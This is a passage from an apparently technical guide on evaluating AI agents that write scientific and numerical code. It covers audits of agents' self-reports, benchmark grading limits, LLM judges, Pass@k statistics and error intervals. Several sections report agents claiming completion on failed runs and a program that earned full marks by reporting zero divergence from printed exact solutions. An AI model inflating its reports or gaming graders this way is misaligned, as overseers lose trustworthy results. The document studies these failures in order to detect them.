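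Most developers don't yet publish enough for an outsider to attempt an audit. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### What a report is worth and what an audit costs

Self-reports are imperfect, but they still count as evidence. In the worked example, every run the team reported as a failure had in fact failed, so the user could discard those ten without checking. The Judge Agent's warnings help in the same way. Most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could not certify were also traceable after all, so a user who threw out everything unverified would lose a lot of good work.

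How much an agent's final message helps a user judge a run depends on how differently the agent reports correct and flawed runs. In *FrontierChallenge* the difference was small. Before reading the message, a user would have given a run a 12.5% chance of passing. A claim of completion raised that to 14.5%, and the absence of one lowered it to 5.5%. If the agent had claimed completion in only 10% of its failed runs, with everything else unchanged, a claim would have raised the chance to 56%.

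Checking agents' output also takes a lot of time. Gusev and Bernal Neira let agents work on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the output would take them months. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Audits can also disagree with each other. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second language model review 30 submissions with the same scoring guide, it passed twice as many as the first.

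A rough rule follows from the arithmetic. An audit is worth its cost if

$$\text{cost of audit} < P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{reported}) \times P(\text{audit finds the flaw}) \times \text{cost of relying on it}.$$

Suppose a wrong result would waste 20 hours of later work and an audit catches 90% of flaws. The audit is worth up to six hours if a third of reported successes are flawed, but only about 43 minutes if 4% are. Whatever the agent reports, a bridge design justifies a much longer audit than an exploratory plot.

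Checks that take little human time, such as comparing hashes, rerunning a short program and scoring it with a fixed measure, should therefore cover every run. People can then read the code for a random sample of the reported successes, and for every result on which something expensive or dangerous depends. The sample should be random because reviewers who look only at suspicious reports never learn how often the convincing ones are wrong.

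### Measuring when a report can be relied on

To measure both rates, evaluators need problems whose answers they know and the agents don't. At the end of each run, the agent should fill in a short form instead of writing free text. It would state whether it finished the task, whether it believes the result is correct, how large the error could be, and where it departed from the request. Separating the first two answers removes the ambiguity that makes the *FrontierChallenge* count hard to interpret. A separate program would then score every result, including those the agent reported as failures.

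Evaluators can then fill in the table of correct and flawed runs for each kind of problem. The error limits that agents report need a separate test. If an agent reports an error limit with 95% confidence, the true error should fall within that limit in about 95% of runs.

Some test problems should be impossible to solve, like those in *SciIntegrity-Bench*. For example, a problem might omit boundary conditions or allow too little memory for the requested accuracy. Evaluators should run these problems with and without pressure to finish, because a team of agents that admits failure only when there is no pressure will be less candid with a user who has a deadline.

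The share of reported successes that are flawed depends on how often the team is right, so a user whose problems are harder than the evaluators' can't rely on the share the evaluators measured. The reporting rates $a$ and $b$ may carry over better, but this would need checking. Random audits of finished work would let the user estimate the share for their own problems. If auditors examined 300 reported successes, chosen at random from independent runs, and found no flaws, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% were flawed, provided their audit would have caught the flaws. They would have to start the count again after any change of model or harness.

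## How outputs should be graded

An evaluator who knows the true solution and measures an agent team's error at 0.1% must still decide whether that is good enough. Many benchmarks set a numerical limit in advance, which is easy to apply and treats every submission alike. But the limit can fail sound work that falls just outside it, or pass poor work if it is too loose or applies to the wrong quantity. Other evaluators give partial credit or have a language model judge the code, so they can notice a badly chosen method or an outdated convention. Those judgments can also be wrong, and good marks for style can hide a wrong answer.

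### A limit for each problem

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) grades PDE solvers automatically as pass or fail. It has 645 problems in 11 families, from heat and waves to incompressible flow. The model receives the equation, the domain, the boundary and initial conditions, and the grid on which it must return the solution. It chooses the mesh, method and solver settings, and writes the program for one of three finite-element libraries. DOLFINx covers all 645 problems, Firedrake covers 510, and deal.II, a C++ library, covers 313.

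The developers keep two solutions to each problem hidden. The reference solution is the answer key. It comes from a formula in 536 problems and from a high-accuracy computation in the other 109. The baseline is a separate, ordinary computation that serves only to set the limits:

$$\tau_{\text{acc}} = \max(10\,e_{\text{base}},\,10^{-6}), \qquad \tau_{\text{time}} = 3\,t_{\text{base}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's relative error against the reference and $t_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline's runtime. A submission must first run and return finite numbers in the right format. Its relative error over the grid must then be at most $\tau_{\text{acc}}$, and its runtime at most $\tau_{\text{time}}$. The factor of ten leaves room for a somewhat coarser mesh or a simpler method than the baseline's. The floor of one in a million matters in 155 problems where the baseline is almost exact.

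One of the published cases is a substance that drifts and diffuses across a unit square:

$$-0.05\,\Delta u + (2,2)\cdot\nabla u = f, \qquad u^* = \sin(2\pi x)\sin(2\pi y).$$

The baseline had an error of $9.02 \times 10^{-5}$ and took 10.4 seconds, so the limits were $9.02 \times 10^{-4}$ and 31.2 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program finished in 2.1 seconds with an error of $9.92 \times 10^{-4}$, and failed by 10%. It used quadratic elements on a mesh with 64 intervals a side. If its error shrank with the cube of the spacing, as is usual for such elements, 67 intervals would have been enough. Here are all four published cases, each with a program by Gemini:

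| Problem | Error | Limit | Time | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz, disc | $6.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.2 s | 21.1 s | pass |
| Drift and diffusion, square | $9.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.1 s | 31.2 s | too inaccurate |
| Elasticity, quarter disc | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 7.5 s | 4.8 s | too slow |
| Helmholtz, square with a hole | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.3 s | 28.1 s | too inaccurate |

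The elasticity program was more accurate than the baseline but failed because it ran over the time limit by less than three seconds. The last program failed with an error of 0.00013%, while the loosest error limit in the benchmark would pass an answer that was 49% off. Limits this loose are rare (the median is 0.23%), and the developers suggest capping them. But the limits depend on how well the baseline did, not on how accurate a solution needs to be.

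The grader could also pass a program that doesn't solve the problem. The developers withhold the exact solution, but in all four of these cases the boundary condition given to the model is the same formula. A program that evaluated this formula at every grid point would pass almost instantly with no error. Gemini's programs evidently didn't do this, since their errors are those of real computations. Supplying the boundary values as numbers would prevent this shortcut.

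### Pass rates and stages

These are the pass rates when each system had one attempt and could not run its program first:

| System | DOLFINx | Firedrake | deal.II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| CodePDE with GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 25.3% | 24.6% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 43.6% | 28.8% | 16.6% |
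| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Mini-SWE with GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 12.9% | 0.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates matter less than why the programs failed. Most systems failed mainly because their programs did not run or returned invalid output. The stronger models' programs more often ran but were too inaccurate or too slow. With Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini's programs ran but were too inaccurate. With deal.II, 35.1% were accurate but too slow. A user who didn't mind waiting would therefore accept 67.4% of Gemini's deal.II programs, about twice the official pass rate of 32.3%.

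The developers tested whether the ranking depended on their accuracy and time limits. On DOLFINx, Gemini stayed first when they varied the accuracy factor from 2 to 100 and the time factor from 1 to 5. Varying the time factor changed pass rates by at most four percentage points. They did not report the same test for deal.II, where the time limit matters most.

GPT-5.4 also had up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback after each failure. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% on DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% on Firedrake and from 19.2% to 26.8% on deal.II. Much of the gain came from fixing compilation errors, wrong library calls and invalid output. But after an accuracy failure, the feedback could include the true relative error, which is unknown for an unsolved problem.

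### Which error to measure

*PDEAgent-Bench* uses relative error over the whole grid because this measure has no units, so one rule can cover temperatures, displacements and flow speeds. But it averages over the grid, so it can miss a large error in the one place that matters.

Take a circuit board with 10,000 grid points. The temperature is 50 °C everywhere except at the four points on a chip, which reach 100 °C. An agent team's mesh is too coarse for the chip, so its program gives 80 °C there and the right temperature everywhere else. The relative error is

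$$\frac{\sqrt{4 \times 20^2}}{\sqrt{9996 \times 50^2 + 4 \times 100^2}} \approx 0.8\%.$$

If the chip fails above 90 °C, an evaluator with a 1% limit would pass a solution that makes a doomed chip look safe. Other measures give very different results for the same solution:

| Measure | Error |
|---|---|
| Relative error over the board, in kelvin | 0.12% |
| Relative error over the board, in degrees Celsius | 0.80% |
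| Relative error over the board, as the rise above 50 °C | 40% |
| Mean temperature | 0.008 °C |
| Largest error at any point | 20 °C |

Moving the zero of the temperature scale alone changes the relative error from 0.12% to 40%. Relative error can also exaggerate a small mistake when the true value is close to zero. In the metal bar, the program with ten intervals gives an answer that is 1.2% too low at time 0.1. By time 1 the midpoint has cooled to 0.005 degrees, and the answer is 11% too low, although it is off by only 0.0006 degrees. The $10^{-12}$ that Du and colleagues add to the denominator is far too small to prevent this.

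The measured error also depends on where the evaluator samples the solution. *PDE-Agents* (2026) describes a problem with a constant source where the error at the mesh points is about $10^{-10}$ on every mesh, while the error over whole elements shrinks at the normal second-order rate. For $-u'' = 1$ on a bar with eight linear elements, the computed solution is exact at the mesh points but too low midway between them, by up to 1.6% of the peak. An evaluator should therefore choose the scoring points independently of the program's mesh.

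A better rule names the quantity $q$ that the user needs and combines an absolute tolerance $a$ with a relative one $r$:

$$|\hat q - q| \;\le\; a + r\,|q|.$$

With $a = 0.01$ degrees and $r = 2\%$, the bar's midpoint passes at both times. The board's hottest temperature fails because it is 20 degrees off and the rule allows about 2.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even a well-chosen limit gives wrong verdicts if the answer key or the problem statement is faulty. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited all 65 test problems in SciCode, the benchmark of research-level programming. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused correct programs to fail. One test required agreement to one part in $10^{15}$, which is close to the rounding error of double precision, so a correct program could fail by rounding differently. One answer in the key had the wrong sign. The most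 common scientific defect was an answer key that depended on a convention the problem didn't state.

SciCode also fails a whole problem if any of its steps fails, so one bad test can cancel several correct answers. After the corrections, the scores of twelve models rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on individual steps, and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems. The size of the rise depends partly on Hu and colleagues' view of what a fair problem should state, because they did all the reviewing themselves and stating a missing convention gives models information they lacked.

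In other benchmarks, most rejected outputs are actually wrong. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) examined 100 outputs that a numerical comparison had rejected. Of these, 89 had genuine errors, eight failed only because of how the program presented the result, and three failed because the question was ambiguous.

Grading programs can accept wrong work and reject correct work. *AInsteinBench* (2025) warns that loose numerical bounds can pass bad repairs and that strict iteration limits can reject good ones. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Liu, Dai and colleagues had agents rebuild scientific and engineering software, and recorded 28 defects in their own graders. Twenty-four of these caused the graders to reject correct work, and two caused them to accept wrong work. The researchers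 had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

The most serious defect was in the grader for a fluid-dynamics task, which accepted the divergence a program reported instead of calculating it from the velocities. Divergence measures how far the computed flow violates conservation of mass. A 134-line program with no grid received full marks by evaluating exact solutions printed in the task and reporting zero divergence. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that this task showed agents could write genuine flow solvers.

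They recommend that graders calculate such figures from the submitted output, and they suggest two other checks. One is to solve every problem by its prescribed method and see whether the result passes. The first time they did this, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. The other is to investigate the answer key when independently written programs agree with one another but not with the key. This exposed several faults, but in one case the key was right even though four programs agreed on a different number.

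### Partial credit and the PETSc study

A pass also conceals how good the work is. On DOLFINx, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 had similar pass rates, but the typical error in GPT-5.4's passing solutions was ten times larger. (They passed different problems, so this comparison is rough.) Zhang, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc*, tried to grade more finely. PETSc is a library of parallel solvers with over 6,000 functions. An evaluating agent compiles and runs each submitted program and applies 14 checks:

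- Four are gates. The program has to compile, run, avoid memory errors and follow PETSc's basic usage rules, or it scores zero.
- Two measure accuracy and runtime.
- Eight assess quality, including readability, choice of solver and error handling. A language model contributes to six of these, and fixed rules decide the other two.

Each program is scored out of 100, with weights of 35% for correctness, 20% for PETSc conventions, and 15% each for speed, code quality and suitability of the method. Three models each made three attempts at six problems, producing 54 programs. In the latest results, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.9 and GPT-5.2 32.6. Of the 54 programs, 25 scored zero and 13 scored above 80, so an average of 39 is far from most of their scores.

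The finer grading revealed a weakness in error handling that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Twenty of the 29 programs that passed the gates got the same low mark for it, mostly because they did not use PETSc's current method of checking for errors. A fixed rule, not the language-model judge, detected this.

The accuracy score falls steeply as error increases. For a relative error $\varepsilon$, it is $e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}$, with a default $\tau$ of $10^{-6}$. An error of one in a million gives a score of 0.37, and an error of one in 100,000 gives 0.00005. A program with an error of 0.1% would meet the accuracy limit on at least half of the problems in *PDEAgent-Bench*, but its score under this formula would be effectively zero. Counting correct digits instead would distinguish an error of 0.1% from one of 50%.

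A larger problem is that adding the marks together lets a program that runs but gives a completely wrong answer earn 65 points, because correctness has a weight of only 35%. Gemini's programs for a stiff system of chemical reactions were clean and well structured but inaccurate, and one scored 49. MooseBench's weighted fidelity score has a similar weakness, since a file with half the correct diffusivity loses few points. MOOSEnger's developers avoided this by reporting separate marks for accuracy and agreement with the prompt.

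### Testing a language-model grader

A simple first test of a model judge is to replace it with another model. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 12 programs that GPT-5.2 had already graded. The totals differed by 1.1 points on average and by 4.5 at most. The judges control only about a third of the total, so the average gap would be about three points if the total counted only the parts they judge. The small gap is reassuring, but both models could reward qualities that experts would not. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the judges' scores with those of PETSc's maintainers but have not yet done so.

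Other researchers have compared judges with people. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts graded a sample of answers again without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time on whether code broke a stated requirement. Some agreement happens by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

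$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have given about 49% agreement. It still disagreed with the annotators on about one submission in seven.

Comparing an AI judge with human experts can mislead when the experts disagree. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of several experts' ratings, but compare the experts with one another. This gives the judge an easier target, because one expert's quirks have less effect on the median. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) instead compared each person with the median of the others. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies fell short of this human baseline overall, and neither newer models nor teams of judges consistently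 improved the results. For nearly half of the commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes), human ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. He, Shan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for disputed items separately. Their tasks were matters of taste, though, and experts may agree more about whether a solver suits a stiff problem.

Evaluators can test a judge the same way they test a checking agent, by giving it correct programs and programs with seeded faults. They should also make changes that ought not to affect the verdict, since *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that verdicts depend on the model, the task format and the prompt. Berman and colleagues replaced the comments in solvers with comments from a solver for a different equation. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even though it had been able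 to run them. Gemini 3.7 Flash was largely unaffected.

When Hamdi and colleagues' three judges disagreed, a fourth model settled the dispute and was not allowed to do so by majority vote. It can be hard to tell whether a judge's objection is right. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a language-model reviewer objected to 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their hidden tests. The researchers extracted the inputs mentioned in each objection and ran both the program and the reference on them. The results differed in two cases and agreed in nine, and the other nine objections gave no usable input. Even a difference doesn't prove that the program is wrong, because the specification may allow both results.

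### What to compute and what to judge

Evaluators should compute everything that has a definite answer: whether the program runs, how large its error is in the quantity the user needs, how long it takes, whether it conserves the quantities it should, and whether its coefficients match the request. A language model can judge whether the method suits the problem, whether the documentation is clear, and whether an unstated assumption is reasonable. Evaluators should report the model's scores beside the computed results but never add the two together, so that good style can't compensate for a wrong answer. They should set the accuracy limit based on the intended use before they see any results.

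Some verdicts will still be in doubt because the reference may be inaccurate. If the reference may be off by up to $\delta$ and a program's measured error is $e$, its true error is between $e - \delta$ and $e + \delta$. The program should pass if $e + \delta$ is within the limit and fail if $e - \delta$ is above it. Otherwise, grading it requires a more accurate reference. This doubt doesn't apply to the drift-and-diffusion program above, because its reference was exact. For the 109 problems in *PDEAgent-Bench* without a formula for the solution, the last refinement of the mesh changed the solution by a median of 0.011% and at most 0.86%, so a few close verdicts there could be wrong.

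When a program and the answer key disagree for no obvious reason, someone who has seen neither should solve the problem by a different method. When a judge objects to a program that passes every test, the judge should name an input on which the program fails, and the evaluator should run the program on that input. If the dispute is about what the problem means, two experts should interpret it independently. If their interpretations differ, the evaluator should accept both or rewrite the problem. After correcting a grader, Liu and colleagues rescore the saved submissions. If the correction added information to the problem statement, they also rerun the agents.

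## How many runs are needed, and how errors should be reported

A grader judges one run, and the same team may get a different result the next time it tries the problem. Evaluators therefore repeat runs, but they disagree about how to summarize the results. Users who can check candidate programs care whether at least one of several trials succeeds, while those who have to use whatever a single run returns care whether all of them do.

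Hamdi and colleagues say the choice between Pass@3 and Pass^3 depends on what the user can do with the output. Pass@3 is relevant when the user can generate several candidates and check them independently, and Pass^3 is relevant when the user relies on the same system repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants and unattended systems. An agent that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody reviews it.

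### Pass@k and Pass^k

Suppose an evaluator runs each of $M$ tasks $n$ times, and task $i$ succeeds $c_i$ times. The standard estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{Pass@}k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \widehat{\text{Pass\^{}}k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator of each fraction is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ trials, and the numerator is the number of those picks that contain only failures (for Pass@k) or only successes (for Pass^k).

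Suppose two systems each attempt ten tasks, with five trials per task. System A solves eight of the tasks in every trial and never solves the other two. System B solves each task in four of its five trials.

| | Average success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| System B | 80% | 100% | 40% |

There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials for each of B's tasks. Six of these picks include the one failure, four contain only successes, and none contains only failures.

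A user with a good way of checking results should prefer B, because it can solve every task. Without one, A is preferable, provided the user can find out which kinds of task it fails. But A's consistency can also make its errors harder to notice, which Pass^3 does not measure. If A gets a task wrong, running it again gives another failure, perhaps with the same wrong answer. B's runs will often disagree, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong.

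Pass@k also assumes a perfect check. Suppose each of B's trials has an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, and the user makes up to three attempts and keeps the first program that passes a check. If the check accepts every correct program and half of the wrong ones, the user ends up with a correct program 89% of the time, compared with a true Pass@3 of 99%.

Cubing the observed success rate overestimates Pass^3 on average. If the true success rate is 80%, Pass^3 is 51.2%, but cubing the rate observed in five trials gives 58.5% on average. The estimator above averages 51.2%. Even with that estimator, five trials are few, because each task's estimated Pass^3 can only be 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%. A single failure in five lowers it from 100% to 40%.

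Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. If $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$, their score is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks. A scores 1 and B scores 0.36. A system that always fails would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. A system with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2 with five runs per task, because some tasks would look consistent by luck. Consistency was low across the 15 models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

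### Intervals for rare failures

A failure rate needs an interval, especially when failures are rare. Yang reports that 1.5% of the Judge Agent's cases were silent failures, which is 2 in 134, without an interval. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every failure rate $p$ that would not make the observed count surprising. For $X$ failures in 134 cases, its ends satisfy

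$$P(X \ge 2 \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 2 \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

The true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.3%. This range accounts only for chance, not for the mix of easy and adversarial cases.

The formula in most textbooks adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives −0.6% to 3.5%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out plausible higher ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this formula for model evaluations because averages over many questions are approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for small ones. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width,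 which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%. Most benchmarks of agent teams in scientific computing have between ten and a few hundred problems, so the second paper's advice suits them better.

They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent runs is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

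For 2 failures in 134 it gives 0.4% to 5.3%, almost the same as the exact interval.

When no run fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. After 134 cases without a failure, the limit would be 2.2%, so even a perfect record on a benchmark of that size can't establish that fewer than one run in 100 fails.

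### Why 17 tasks run five times are not 85 runs

All these formulas assume independent runs. Repeated trials of one task are not independent, because a task that defeats a team once will probably defeat it again. The within-task correlation $\rho$ measures this. It is 0 if two trials of the same task are no more alike than trials of different tasks, and 1 if all trials of a task end the same way. With $m$ trials per task, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information about the average is

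$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_{\text{runs}}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 17 tasks run five times each with $\rho = 0.8$, the effective number of independent runs is $85/4.2$, or about 20. If all 85 runs succeeded and were treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.5%. If repeated runs of the same task always had the same outcome, there would be only 17 independent observations, and the limit would rise to 16%.

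The 17 tasks and five trials per task come from FEM-Bench, and Hamdi and colleagues published the number of successes on each task. Their best team, with GPT-6 Astra coding and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, succeeded in 79 of 85 trials. It succeeded in all five trials on 15 tasks, in three on the hardest plate-bending task, and in one on the Specht shape functions. These counts give a correlation of about 0.57 between trials of the same task, so the 85 trials are equivalent to about 26 independent ones.

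One can also get an interval by resampling whole tasks, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 17 tasks at random from the 17, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all five trials of every task drawn, and calculate the success rate.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

| Method | 95% interval for the success rate of 92.9% |
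|---|---|
| Exact interval, treating 85 runs as independent | 85% to 97% |
| Resampling whole tasks | 81% to 100% |
| Wilson interval with 26 effective runs | 77% to 98% |

Resampling gives a reasonable lower end for the interval, but the upper end of 100% can't be right, because the team failed six times. The upper end reaches 100% because about one resample in eight contains neither of the tasks the team failed. The Wilson interval with the effective number is only a rough approximation, but it avoids this problem. Ning and colleagues resampled by task when they compared written and ready-made checks, which is partly why their interval was so wide.

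Tasks can also be related to each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ.

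To correct for this, Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier evaluations and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to 93–98% for average success rates, but it worked less well for Pass@16. FEM-Bench has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 17 tasks cover 11 distinct problems, and the hardest plate-bending task requires the Specht functions, which the team also failed to write in a separate task. If the team failed both tasks because of those functions, the six failures have a single cause.

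### More tasks or more trials

Miller gives the variance of an average score over $M$ tasks with $K$ trials each as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is the variation between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2$ is the average variation between trials of one task. More trials reduce only the second term. The counts for the FEM-Bench team lead to these standard errors:

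| Design | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks, one trial each | 17 | 6.3 points |
| 17 tasks, five trials each | 85 | 5.1 points |
| 17 tasks, unlimited trials | unlimited | 4.8 points |
| 85 tasks, one trial each | 85 | 2.8 points |

For estimating average success, 85 different tasks would therefore have been much better than 17 tasks run five times. But a single trial per task can't distinguish system A from system B. Estimating Pass^k requires at least $k$ trials per task, and preferably several more. For other purposes, it is better to run one or two trials on as many different tasks as possible. Tasks with trustworthy answers are expensive to make, which is presumably why small benchmarks with repeated trials are so common.

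### Comparing two systems

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for every system, and taking the difference on each task removes much of that shared variation. The FEM-Bench team had a Pass^3 of 88.8%, against 79.4% for Fable alone in a single response. The standard error of this 9.4-point gap is 12.2 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but 6.2 points if it is calculated from the differences on the 17 tasks.

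The gap could still be due to chance. On Pass^3, the team did better on three tasks, worse on none, and tied on 14. If both systems were equally good, all three differences would favor the same system a quarter of the time.

Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know whether a change to a system raised its score on a fixed set of tasks. Then the variation between tasks doesn't matter, and repeated runs settle the question. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Within a single configuration, the highest and lowest scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A published improvement of two or three points from one run could therefore be luck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that a small p-value doesn't help if each system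 ran only once, since the test then establishes a difference between two runs and not between two methods. (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is a book-length guide to evaluating such systems.)

If scores vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of complete runs each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ is about

$$15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

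Bjarnason and colleagues' median $\sigma$ was 1.5 points, so detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs per system, and detecting one point takes 36. Scores on small benchmarks vary more. The FEM-Bench team's scores would vary by about 4.2 points from one pass through the 17 tasks to the next, so detecting even a five-point difference from a similar system would take 11 passes.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not remove this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found about as much variation at temperature zero as at the recommended settings, because small rounding differences in the computing hardware can change a word early in a run. In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Temperature zero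 also changes the system being tested, and one model's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because the agent may then always solve tasks it used to solve most of the time, and never solve tasks it used to solve occasionally.

Models also change between evaluations. During the FEM-Bench study, a hosting company withdrew the version of DeepSeek V4 Flash in use, so Hamdi and colleagues had to finish the last nine runs of each kind with other hosts. Evaluators should record the exact version and host, and alternate the runs of competing systems so that an update affects them all. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time, because an agent's reliability can decline without notice as its surroundings change. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the ranking of agents can also depend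 on the choice of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the runtime and the judge.

### How a results table can mislead

Leaving out unfinished runs can reverse a ranking. For the 510 runs with each FEM-Bench harness, Hamdi and colleagues counted a run with no submission as a failure. Leaving those runs out would have favoured OpenHands, which had far more of them:

| | Unfinished runs | Success, all runs | Success, finished runs only |
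|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | 9 | 69.6% | 70.9% |
| OpenHands | 85 | 63.1% | 75.8% |

Average errors have the same weakness. Suppose six of ten programs finish with an error of 1% and four crash. If a better harness allows three of the crashed programs to finish with errors of 10%, the average error over finished programs rises from 1% to 4%, even though more programs now produce solutions. Evaluators should report the number of failures beside any average error. They should also include failed runs in the total cost, as Ning and colleagues' study does.

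Results also stop being comparable when one system gets more attempts than another. In Du and colleagues' comparison, the CodePDE figures are the best of 12 attempts, while AutoNumerics chooses among up to five programs of its own. The extra attempts favoured CodePDE, the baseline, so they don't explain AutoNumerics' lead. But extra attempts can make a large difference. If a system's errors typically vary by a factor of ten from run to run, following a log-normal distribution, the best of 12 runs will have an error about 40 times smaller than a typical run, even though the system hasn't improved. If picking the best run requires the true answer, a user with an unsolved problem can't get that result.

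Choosing which problems to report has a similar effect. A system that failed on half of 200 problems would still have 100 successes to report. Du and colleagues published 24 results from 200 problems, including two clear failures, which suggests that they weren't simply picking successes. But even if the 19 problems with explicit exact solutions had been a random sample, two failures in 19 would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 33%. Reporting all 200 would have narrowed that range considerably. If 200 are too many to examine, the evaluator can choose a random sample before running anything.

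Summaries of error can hide failures as well. A geometric mean multiplies $n$ errors together and takes the $n$th root, so one extremely small error can outweigh several large ones. A solver with an error of 50% on four problems and $10^{-15}$ on a fifth has a geometric mean error of 0.06%, although it is useless on four of the five. Very small errors also lower AutoNumerics' mean. Counting every error below one in a million as exactly one in a million raises it from $9 \times 10^{-9}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still far below CodePDE's. A list of the individual errors, with the median and the share within the required tolerance, is more informative than any single mean.

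### Weak baselines

The best-documented reporting problem in this field, comparing new methods with weak versions of standard ones, predates agent teams. Before 2024, many researchers trained neural networks to solve differential equations faster than standard methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed such work on fluids and related problems in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had compared their network with a weak version of one.

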